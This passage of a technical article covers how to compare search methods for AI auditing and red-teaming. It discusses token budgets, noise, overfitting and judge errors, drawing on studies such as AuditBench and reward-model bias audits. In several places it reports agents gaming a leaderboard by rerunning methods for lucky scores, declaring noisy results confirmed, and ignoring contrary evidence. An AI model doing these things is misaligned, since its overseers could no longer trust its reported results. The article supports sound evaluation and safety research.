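OpenAI's comparison for GPT-Red counted target queries, for example, while Wang and colleagues gave each reward-model search 320 candidates.

Token counts for two auditing tools show how widely the split can vary. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) counted tokens for SimpleAudit, their own tool for comparing the safety of models, and for Petri, an auditing agent from Anthropic. In both tools, one model questions the target over several turns and another grades the transcript.

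| | Questioning model | Target | Judge | Total per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleAudit | 34% | 48% | 18% | 422,000 tokens |
| Petri | 65% | 15% | 19% | 717,000 tokens |

Counting only the questioning model's tokens would miss two thirds of SimpleAudit's use but only a third of Petri's.

Some studies report only part of their token use. *EvoFlux* (Bhandari, Yue and colleagues, 2026) used an evolutionary loop to repair the plans of small agents, and reports 4 to 20 times fewer planner tokens per solved task than ReAct, which alternates reasoning with tool calls. But the loop also runs a judge model five times on every workable plan, and the planner token count excludes these runs. The judge for the small planners had 20 billion parameters, compared with 1.5 to 4 billion for the planners, so the true saving may be much smaller.

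Comparing search methods by number of candidates is sometimes fair. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) compares a proposer of reward functions that learns from its results with one that never changes, giving both the same amount of training. Each reward function is scored by training a model with it, and writing the function takes negligible compute by comparison, so equal numbers of candidates mean nearly equal compute. The best reward function from the unchanging proposer gave a result 2.7% below that of the learning one.

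### A budget dominated by judging

In this invented example, an auditor searches for system prompts that make a chat model give dangerous advice. Writing each prompt takes 5,000 proposer tokens in a flat search and 30,000 in a loop. The auditor tests each prompt on 100 user messages. For each message, the target uses 1,500 tokens to read it and reply, and the judge uses 3,000 to read the exchange and apply long marking instructions.

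| | Independent draw | Loop proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer | 5,000 | 30,000 |
| Target, 100 messages | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| Judge, 100 exchanges | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Total tokens | 455,000 | 480,000 |
| Candidates from 100 million tokens | 219 | 208 |

The loop still uses six times as many proposer tokens per candidate, but only 5% more tokens in total. Giving the flat search six times as many candidates would therefore heavily bias the comparison in its favour. If the scorer used no tokens, the same 100 million tokens would be enough for 20,000 independent draws or 3,333 loop proposals.

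In general, if the proposer accounts for a share s of the cost of an independent draw, and a loop proposal uses c times as many proposer tokens, then a loop candidate costs

1 + s(c − 1)

times as much as an independent one. Here s is 1.1% and c is 6, which gives 1.05. If s were 34%, the questioning model's share in SimpleAudit, the factor would be 2.7, and at Petri's 65% it would be 4.3. These last two figures are only rough guides, since the questioning models in those tools hold conversations instead of writing single candidates.

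The factor also depends on how thoroughly the search tests each candidate. With ten messages per system prompt instead of 100, a loop candidate would use 1.5 times as many tokens as an independent one, and with a single message, 3.6 times as many. A red-teaming search therefore resembles program search much more when it tries each prompt once than when it estimates how often each prompt works.

The reward-model audit was closer to the invented example because judging used the largest share of its tokens, so discounting its result by a factor of six would be wrong.

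### Tokens, money and time

Oved and colleagues report token counts because prices change, and suggest that readers multiply by the current rate to get the cost. But providers usually charge several rates. According to *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 cost $5 per million input tokens, $25 per million output tokens and $0.50 per million input tokens cached from an earlier call.

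Evolutionary proposals consist largely of input tokens, which are priced lower than output tokens, so token counts overstate how much more they cost than independent samples. Suppose a proposal has 20,000 input tokens and 4,000 output tokens, and an independent sample has 1,000 and 3,000. The proposal uses six times as many tokens, but at these prices it costs only 2.5 times as much (20 cents versus 8 cents). If half the proposal's input came from the cache, the cost ratio would fall to 1.9.

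These figures are invented, and the actual ratio depends on how much text successive prompts share, but caching can save a lot. The benchmark audits priced in the same paper each read roughly 100,000 to 600,000 cached tokens but cost only about $0.60 on average. Zhang, Liu and colleagues set their budgets in dollars and price input and output separately, but apply no cache discount. This makes their comparisons easier to reproduce but may overcharge methods that repeat long prompts. They also leave out the cost of running the scorer.

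Even at fixed prices, the number of iterations is a poor measure of cost. On one task, the same budget paid for 53 iterations of AdaEvolve, 60 of CostAda and 80 of EvoX, and the cost of an iteration varied four- to sixfold within a run.

Spending more tokens on each candidate can also improve results. Ishibashi and colleagues gave two evolutionary systems 40 million tokens each on circle packing. One wrote each program in a single call, while the other used a coding agent that could test and correct its work before submitting it. The agent produced fewer programs but reached higher scores. Because both systems had the same token limit, extra compute doesn't explain the agent's advantage, as it might have if the comparison had matched the number of programs instead.

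Independent sampling can finish sooner than evolutionary search when machines are plentiful. Beck and colleagues aimed for a practical running time instead of the fewest samples. Their best circle packing took 14 rounds of 512 edits, which ran for four and a half hours on eight GPUs. With 14 times as many GPUs, the same number of independent draws could finish in about 20 minutes, while each round of evolutionary search would still have to wait for the previous one. On the original eight GPUs, the two methods would take about the same time.

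### A protocol for equal-cost comparisons

1. Choose the budget unit before the search starts, based on the largest expense, and give every method the same total. Include retries, failed candidates, calls that steer the search and repeated scoring.
2. Log every model call with its role (proposer, target or judge), model, time, and input, cached and output tokens. For each candidate, also record its parent, its score and whatever an audit of the scorer would need, such as how many test messages the target actually answered.
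3. Give the flat search the same proposer, scorer and starting material as the loop. Let it use any remaining budget for more draws or for retesting its best candidates.
4. Plot the best result against cumulative cost for both methods, and state how much the last doubling of the budget added to each.
5. Repeat each search, report the uncertainty, and fix the number and length of runs in advance or choose them using separate runs.
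6. Apply the same audit to the top candidates of both methods, and publish the results from before and after it. Inside the loop, check each new best candidate before it can become a parent.
7. Report candidates, target queries, judge calls, tokens, money and time together, so that readers with different expenses can redo the comparison for themselves.

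## How an iterative search overfits to its own hypotheses

Two searches can use the same number of tokens and still differ in how many of their findings are real. A false hypothesis can survive because it scored well by luck, the search kept testing on the same data, early winners crowded out the alternatives, or the judge was wrong. Luck affects best-of-N sampling as much as iterative search, but the other problems tend to grow with the number of rounds.

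### The best of many noisy scores

Suppose an auditor tests 256 candidate biases in a reward model and none of them has any real effect. The auditor tests each candidate on 64 pairs of responses, and the difference in reward varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 4. The average over 64 pairs then has a standard error of 4/√64 = 0.5. The highest of 256 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.83 standard deviations above the mean. The best candidate will therefore appear to raise the reward by 2.83 × 0.5, or about 1.4, even though its effect on new pairs will average zero.

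That is larger than the effect of triple spacing in the final test of the reward-model audit. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this problem the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. Even if every estimate is unbiased, choosing the highest one favours candidates whose errors happened to be positive, so the winner's true value is usually lower than its estimate.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the value expected before measurement. If real effects vary around zero with standard deviation s, and an estimate has standard error e, the best guess is the measured value times s²/(s² + e²). Suppose s is 0.5. A candidate that scored 1.4 on 64 pairs, with e = 0.5, shrinks to 0.7. Another that scored 1.2 on 256 pairs, with e = 0.25, shrinks only to 0.96 and so ranks higher. Shrinkage changes the ranking only when candidates have unequal amounts of data, as they do in a loop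 that retests its survivors.

The auditor can estimate s from the scores, because their variance should be about s² + e². In the example with no real effects, the variance would be close to 0.25, which is what noise alone produces. The estimate of s would then be close to zero, and so would every shrunken score.

The Bonferroni correction for multiple comparisons is stricter, because it multiplies each p-value by the number of candidates. With 256 candidates, a result must be 3.55 standard errors above zero to be significant at the 5% level, so the apparent effect must reach about 1.77.

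The correction makes real effects harder to confirm. To have a 90% chance of detecting a true effect of 1.0, an auditor needs about 137 pairs for a single candidate but about 370 pairs per candidate when testing 256, or roughly 96,000 in total. Testing in two stages reduces the total to fewer than 19,000. The auditor screens all 256 candidates on 64 pairs each, then tests the best ten on about 240 new pairs each and corrects only for those ten. However, a bias with a true effect of 1.0 has only about a 60% chance of reaching the top ten. Taking 30 finalists raises that chance to about 80% but increases the number of new pairs needed from 2,400 to about 8,500.

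A language model running the search may exploit noise deliberately. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents compete on a leaderboard to invent ways of training faults such as sycophancy out of small models. A monitor flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 of those cases, the agent had rerun the same method in the hope of a better score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". The candidates were training methods, so the results apply to behaviour discovery only by analogy.

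The best score from five identical runs will on average be 1.16 standard errors too high. Scoring a method by the average of all its runs, instead of the highest, would remove the advantage of rerunning it. The same bias affects honest entries. Chen and colleagues point out that the score of their best method for each fault is biased upwards because it was the highest of roughly 150.

Agents can also mistake noise for evidence without trying to cheat. *Agon* (2026), a paper on an automated research system, describes runs in which the system declared a hypothesis confirmed when the results were statistically indistinguishable from noise. In another, it treated a trial of five episodes as a finished result. A short program that calculates the margin of error could be used to decide whether a result counts, instead of leaving that to the language model.

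### Testing on the same data in every round

An auditor may want every score in a search to be close to its true value. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1, as the judge's preference J(A) does. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a candidate's average over n independent pairs differs from its true score by more than τ is at most 2e^(−2nτ²). For k candidates, the chance that at least one differs by more than τ is at most k times as large. Setting this equal to δ and solving for n gives

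n = ln(2k/δ) / (2τ²).

For 256 candidates, a tolerance of τ = 0.1 and a 5% chance of error, n is about 462, compared with 185 for a single candidate. The number of candidates has little effect because it appears inside a logarithm.

The guarantee requires the auditor to choose the candidates before seeing their scores. Suppose 255 rules for predicting which of two responses a judge will prefer all guess at random. On 462 pairs, every rule will probably score within 10 percentage points of its true accuracy of 50%. The auditor then reverses every rule that scored below 50% and uses the majority vote of all 255 as the 256th hypothesis. This vote will be right on about 72% of the same 462 pairs but only half of new pairs, a gap of 22 points, which is more than twice the tolerance.

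Each rule in the vote is right on about 51.9% of these pairs, and the vote combines 255 small advantages that exist only in this data. The vote could have taken any of 2²⁵⁵ forms, depending on which rules the auditor reversed. Counting every form as a candidate raises the required sample to about 9,000 pairs.

An evolutionary loop does a milder version of this when it scores every round on the same data and the proposer combines features of successful candidates. This overfitting may explain why the gain in the prompt-optimisation run shrank from 5.9 points on the selection data to 0.1 on the test data.

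Adaptive data analysis studies how to ask new questions of the same data after seeing earlier answers. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues showed in 2015 that an analyst can ask many more questions without overfitting if each answer includes carefully chosen random noise, which limits how much any one data point can affect what the analyst sees. With such methods, the data needed grows roughly with the square root of the number of questions, rather than in proportion to that number as it does when every question uses new data.

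Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt's Ladder, also from 2015, is a simpler method designed for machine-learning competitions. The leaderboard reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. With a margin of 0.05, the auditor in the voting example would learn about only one or two of the 255 rules, too few to overfit by combining them in a vote. But the Ladder also hides the scores of candidates that improve too little to set a new best, and an iterative search depends on those scores. The reward-model audit kept 16 survivors per round, and it could not have ranked them from a leaderboard that reports only the best score. The Ladder would work better for occasional checks of the leading candidate on a separate validation set.

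### Fresh batches and cached scores

A loop can avoid the problem by using new prompts in every round. The proposer writes each round's candidates before their test data exists, so the formula holds within the round. For five rounds of 64 candidates, with an overall 5% chance of error, each round needs 473 prompts. A flat search of 320 candidates also needs 473, so both score about 151,000 candidate-prompt pairs. The loop needs five times as many different prompts, but a language model can easily write them.

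Real searches often use much smaller batches. The reward-model audit, for example, drew 32 prompts in most rounds. If two candidates' true scores on the judge's measure differ by 0.1 and each is scored on its own 32 pairs, the worse one can come out ahead about one time in five. Fresh batches keep the search from fitting one set of prompts, but when they are small, the search can drop good candidates by chance.

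Acharya and colleagues avoided this in SPLICE by scoring each prompt once on a validation set and keeping that score for as long as the prompt stayed in the beam. They also calculated how large a fresh batch would have to be instead. To keep the chance that the best true score falls by more than ε in one round below δ, a search that keeps W prompts and writes k edits of each needs at most

n = ln(W(1 + k)/δ) / ε²

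examples per candidate, if the batches are independent. With W = 4, k = 3 and δ = 0.05, that is 145 examples to rule out a drop of 0.2, which was more than most of their batches contained. Ruling out a drop of 0.05 would take about 2,300.

Cached scores have the opposite drawback because a lucky score never gets corrected. If a prompt with a true accuracy of 50% scores 60% by luck, a prompt with a true accuracy of 55% can replace it as leader only if it also gets a lucky score. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that the winning prompt's validation score is biased upwards, so they report its accuracy on a separate test set.

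A test set gives an unbiased result only if nobody has used it to make a choice. Chen and colleagues chose whichever of the leading methods on their leaderboard did best on a benchmark the agents had never seen. They treated that benchmark as validation data and ran the final test with the auditing agent Petri, whose results had played no part in the choice. Wang and colleagues also used two stages in the reward-model audit. Candidates had to pass a Bonferroni-corrected test on validation prompts, and 10 of the 17 that reached the test set then passed a stricter test on it.

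The same problem can affect the development of auditing tools. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that they developed their investigator on the same auditing game they used to test it, so its success rate may not carry over to other models. The overlap is smaller in *AuditBench*, where Sheshadri and colleagues refined their tools on 12 of the 56 models and reported results for all 56. One of the 12 was the model that opposed AI regulation, so tuning may explain part of the improvement some tools brought on that model.

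### When the first theory shapes the rest

More data does not help if every candidate comes from the same early idea. Even without the population collapse seen in red teaming, a loop that rewards strong effects does not specifically favour the broadest accurate description. The line of candidates that ended with triple spacing had earlier included the broader "extra spacing between words". Wang and colleagues warn that a description can be a special case of a more general bias, or a feature that accompanies it.

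People make a similar mistake. In a 1960 experiment, the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. The rule was any three increasing numbers. Someone who suspects "numbers that rise by two" may test 8, 10, 12 and hear that it fits, but testing 1, 2, 9 would tell them more. Only six participants got the rule right on their first announcement.

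Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave language models a similar task. They tested 11 configurations, six of them with a thinking mode, in which the model reasons before it answers. In each of 80 games, the model saw one triple, then alternated for up to 45 turns between guessing the rule and testing a new triple. They called a test *compatible* if the triple fitted the model's current guess and *incompatible* if it did not.

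All 11 configurations ran more compatible tests than incompatible ones. Qwen3-32B in thinking mode ran about seven compatible tests for every incompatible one. Success rates ranged from 6% to 73%, and configurations that ran more incompatible tests tended to find more rules. Other abilities mattered too, since turning on thinking mode in the three Qwen3 models raised their success rates even though it lowered their share of incompatible tests. A game counted as a success if any guess was correct, whether or not the model stuck with it, so success rates measure how often models find the right rule but not whether they recognise it.

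A compatible test is not always a sign of bias. Jhaveri and colleagues cite later work by Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha, who pointed out that such a test can refute a guess that is too broad. If an auditor suspects that a reward model favours all lists, testing more kinds of list may reveal one it doesn't favour. But if the guess is too narrow, every compatible test will succeed. An auditor who suspects that the model favours triple spacing has to try double spaces or stray line breaks to discover that the preference is wider.

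Early leads can redirect an investigation. In one *AuditBench* experiment, the investigating agent could read summaries of conversations that Petri had held with the target. Agents that read them questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them. In half of the runs with summaries, the agent used its questions to test theories from them, such as self-preservation, which other agents almost never raised.

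The summaries helped agents identify some behaviours but made others harder to identify. Agents with access to them identified a habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them, but identified strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 without them. Overall, the success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%. Another tool altered the target's internal activity to make it more honest, but the altered model often reported faults it did not have. Agents followed these false leads, and their success rate fell to 22.3%.

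Agents can also have the right evidence and fail to use it. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara et al., 2026) examines more than 25,000 runs of research agents in eight scientific domains. In 68% of the analysed transcripts, the agent obtained a result but did not take it into account. In 71%, it never revised a belief. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the transcripts and was also one of the three models studied. The labels are based only on what the agents wrote, so some agents may have used evidence without mentioning it.

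An experiment in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) avoids this uncertainty by changing the evidence. Agents answered questions by analysing data, and the researchers edited the data so that it no longer supported the original answer. When the edit removed the evidence, only 35% of runs said the data could not settle the question, and 84% of those runs gave the original answer anyway. When the edited data supported a different answer, 61% of runs followed it and 30% kept the original.

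Some agents may have relied on their background knowledge over the data, which can be reasonable. But in most of the runs that kept the original answer, the agent never mentioned a conflict. This is also a problem for an auditor looking for unfamiliar behaviours, because the proposer may rely on its background knowledge too. Wang and colleagues did not tell their proposer that the search was for reward-model biases, because it might have listed biases described in its training data.

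### Restarts and niches

Restarting a search gives it another chance to begin with a better hypothesis, which is one reason Anthropic's parallel investigators did better together than alone. If 40% of runs start with a promising hypothesis, five independent runs have a 92% chance of including at least one that does. Restarting doesn't help if the proposer begins every run with the same wrong hypothesis.

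Chen and colleagues found that their agents often converged on similar methods. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods followed the same approach. Thirty runs that started from human researchers' ideas did about as well as 30 that chose their own direction, and giving five parallel agents different human ideas did not help. These agents got frequent feedback from benchmark scores, which could correct a poor start. A search for a hidden behaviour may get no such feedback, so its starting ideas could matter more.

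Separate runs also can't build on each other's discoveries. When Chen and colleagues stopped their parallel agents from reading one another's results, the agents closed 17.1% of the gap to a perfect score on the sycophancy benchmarks, compared with 23.3% when they could read them. The researchers ran each version once, so the difference may be due to chance.

Every restart also adds findings to test. Five runs with ten finalists each produce 50 hypotheses instead of ten, so the Bonferroni correction becomes five times stricter. In the earlier example, each finalist would need about 306 new pairs instead of 240, and the total would rise from 2,400 to about 15,300. If two runs on different prompts reach the same description, the match is less likely to be luck, but the runs may still share a mistake if they used the same proposer and judge.

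Niches preserve alternatives within one run, but they do not protect against noise. If an auditor divides the 256 candidates with no real effect into 16 niches of 16, the best in each niche will appear to have an effect of about 0.88. The search then returns 16 false leads instead of one, and all 16 need testing on new data.

Requiring novelty has produced mixed results. In two additional runs by Chen and colleagues, agents could try a method only if a judge model considered it sufficiently new. On the final Petri test, the resulting method did much better than the usual one for power seeking but worse for sycophancy.

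### Selecting for the judge's mistakes

Restarts, niches and new prompts don't change the judge. In the reward-model audit, a mistake by the judge can make a harmless feature look like a bias. Wang and colleagues used several rewriters but only one judge.

They argue that the choice of judge should matter little because their examples are clearly undesirable to people, and they removed candidates that seemed acceptable. This is convincing for triple spacing, but less so for a suggestion to see a mental health professional when a topic is causing distress, which many readers might welcome.

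Judges and people often disagree, as they did in Acharya and colleagues' rubric task. A few such errors matter little when an auditor samples at random, but a search that optimises against the judge will favour outputs that trigger them.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained other reward models to imitate it. As they selected responses more strongly using an imitation, the gold model's score rose and then fell. For best-of-N sampling, the gold score followed the formula d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the selected responses and unselected ones, and α and β depend on the imitation. The score is highest at d = α/(2β).

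The KL divergence for best-of-N is ln N − (N − 1)/N, which grows slowly, from 4.8 at N = 320 to 5.9 at N = 1,000. A loop can use the same 320 candidates in five rounds, keeping the best of 64 each time. One round gives 3.2, and five give at most 15.9, measured against the same chain of edits without selection. Best-of-N would need about 21 million draws to match that maximum. The greater divergence helps the loop find rare behaviours, but it also takes the search further into the region where the scorer's errors may dominate. Gao and colleagues studied responses, so their findings apply to hypotheses only by analogy.

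A more recent experiment by Acharya and colleagues shows that a search can degrade important behaviour that its scorer doesn't measure. They added seven rules to a prompt for grading film reviews. One rule required the target to escalate any text that mentioned "film" or "movie", which lowered the target's measured accuracy whenever it complied. When the search could edit the rules, accuracy was about 10 points higher than when they were frozen, but performance on a measure that included the rules was about 17 points lower. Telling the proposer not to edit the rules did not protect the escalation rule. Freezing the rules' text protected it only partly, because edits elsewhere in the prompt still reduced compliance with it from 96.5% to 66.8%.

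Even a scorer with safeguards can miss a consistent side effect. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly reduced general ability, but their tests could only detect drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods passed, yet all ten lowered the score for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. If training had no effect on this ability, the chance of all ten scores dropping would be 1 in 1,024, assuming the results were independent. Some methods started from the same model, so the true probability is higher.

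A second judge helps if it makes different mistakes. If each judge wrongly approves 2% of worthless candidates, one judge alone will pass about six out of 320. Two judges with independent errors will both pass only about 0.13 of them on average, but if the second judge repeats half of the first one's errors, about three will still get through. Judges trained on similar data may well share errors, so an auditor should measure their agreement on human-labelled examples.

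Using a second judge on all 320 candidates would double the number of judge calls, but using it only on ten finalists would add about 3% if each candidate gets the same number of tests. Saving the second judge for the end also keeps the search from exploiting its errors, as it can with any judge whose scores influence selection.

Combining different scorers during the search also helps. For each fault, Chen and colleagues used three to five benchmarks and took the geometric mean of the improvements, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. The top method then beat the untrained model on an unseen benchmark for all ten faults. When they optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

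### Rounds that look for counterexamples

Iteration can also correct a mistaken hypothesis if some rounds try to prove it wrong. Jhaveri and colleagues tested two ways of encouraging a model to try this, both taken from research on people. In *Think-in-Opposites*, they told the model to pick a property of its last triple and test a triple with the opposite property. In *Dual-Goal*, they asked it to find two rules at once, one for triples that fit and one for triples that don't.

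In the six configurations with thinking mode, average success rose from 42% to 55% with Think-in-Opposites and to 57% with Dual-Goal. In the five without it, Think-in-Opposites raised success from 19% to 25%, but Dual-Goal lowered it to 13%. On a second task, where models had to work out which objects activated a machine, Think-in-Opposites raised average success from 52% to 62% with thinking mode and made no difference without it. Auditors should therefore check that these instructions help the proposer they are using.

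The extra reasoning uses more tokens per turn but can reduce the number of turns needed. With Think-in-Opposites, Qwen3-32B in thinking mode used 41% more tokens per turn but won in an average of 6.4 turns instead of 10.8, which works out to roughly 17% fewer tokens to reach a correct guess.

Ríos-García and colleagues found that the software around a model had little effect on its results. In their analysis, the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the software for 1.5%. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the gains described above, because they compared only two general-purpose designs, and neither required the agent to look for counterexamples.

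In a behaviour search, a useful counterexample separates rival explanations. Suppose a reward model appears to favour unsourced quotations. It might favour quotations in particular, any invented detail, or simply longer responses. Each explanation makes different predictions:

| Edit to the response | Quotations | Invented details | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add an invented quotation | Reward rises | Reward rises | Reward rises |
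| Replace a vague phrase with an invented date of the same length | No change | Reward rises | No change |
| Add a neutral sentence | No change | No change | Reward rises |

Repeating the first edit would make the auditor more confident in all three explanations without distinguishing between them. The other two edits could show which explanation is right. If a loop has 16 survivors and writes 64 candidates per round, testing one counterexample for each survivor would use a quarter of the round's candidates. None of these studies has measured whether that is a good use of the budget in behaviour discovery.

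The agent also has to act on the result. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent that planned its own work spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on updating its beliefs. A protocol that tied every change of belief to specific evidence led agents to reverse some of their initial beliefs, in both directions. Recording predictions in advance makes it harder to explain away a failure. Chen and colleagues required agents to describe each method and the reasons for it before training, and did not let them change the description afterwards.

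Criticism from another model is a weaker check than a test on the target model. *Agon* describes a component that revised research ideas by accepting every objection from a reviewer model without checking it. The reviewer was usually conservative, so the ideas became steadily less ambitious. A loop that abandons a hypothesis whenever a critic objects can discard a true hypothesis as easily as a false one.
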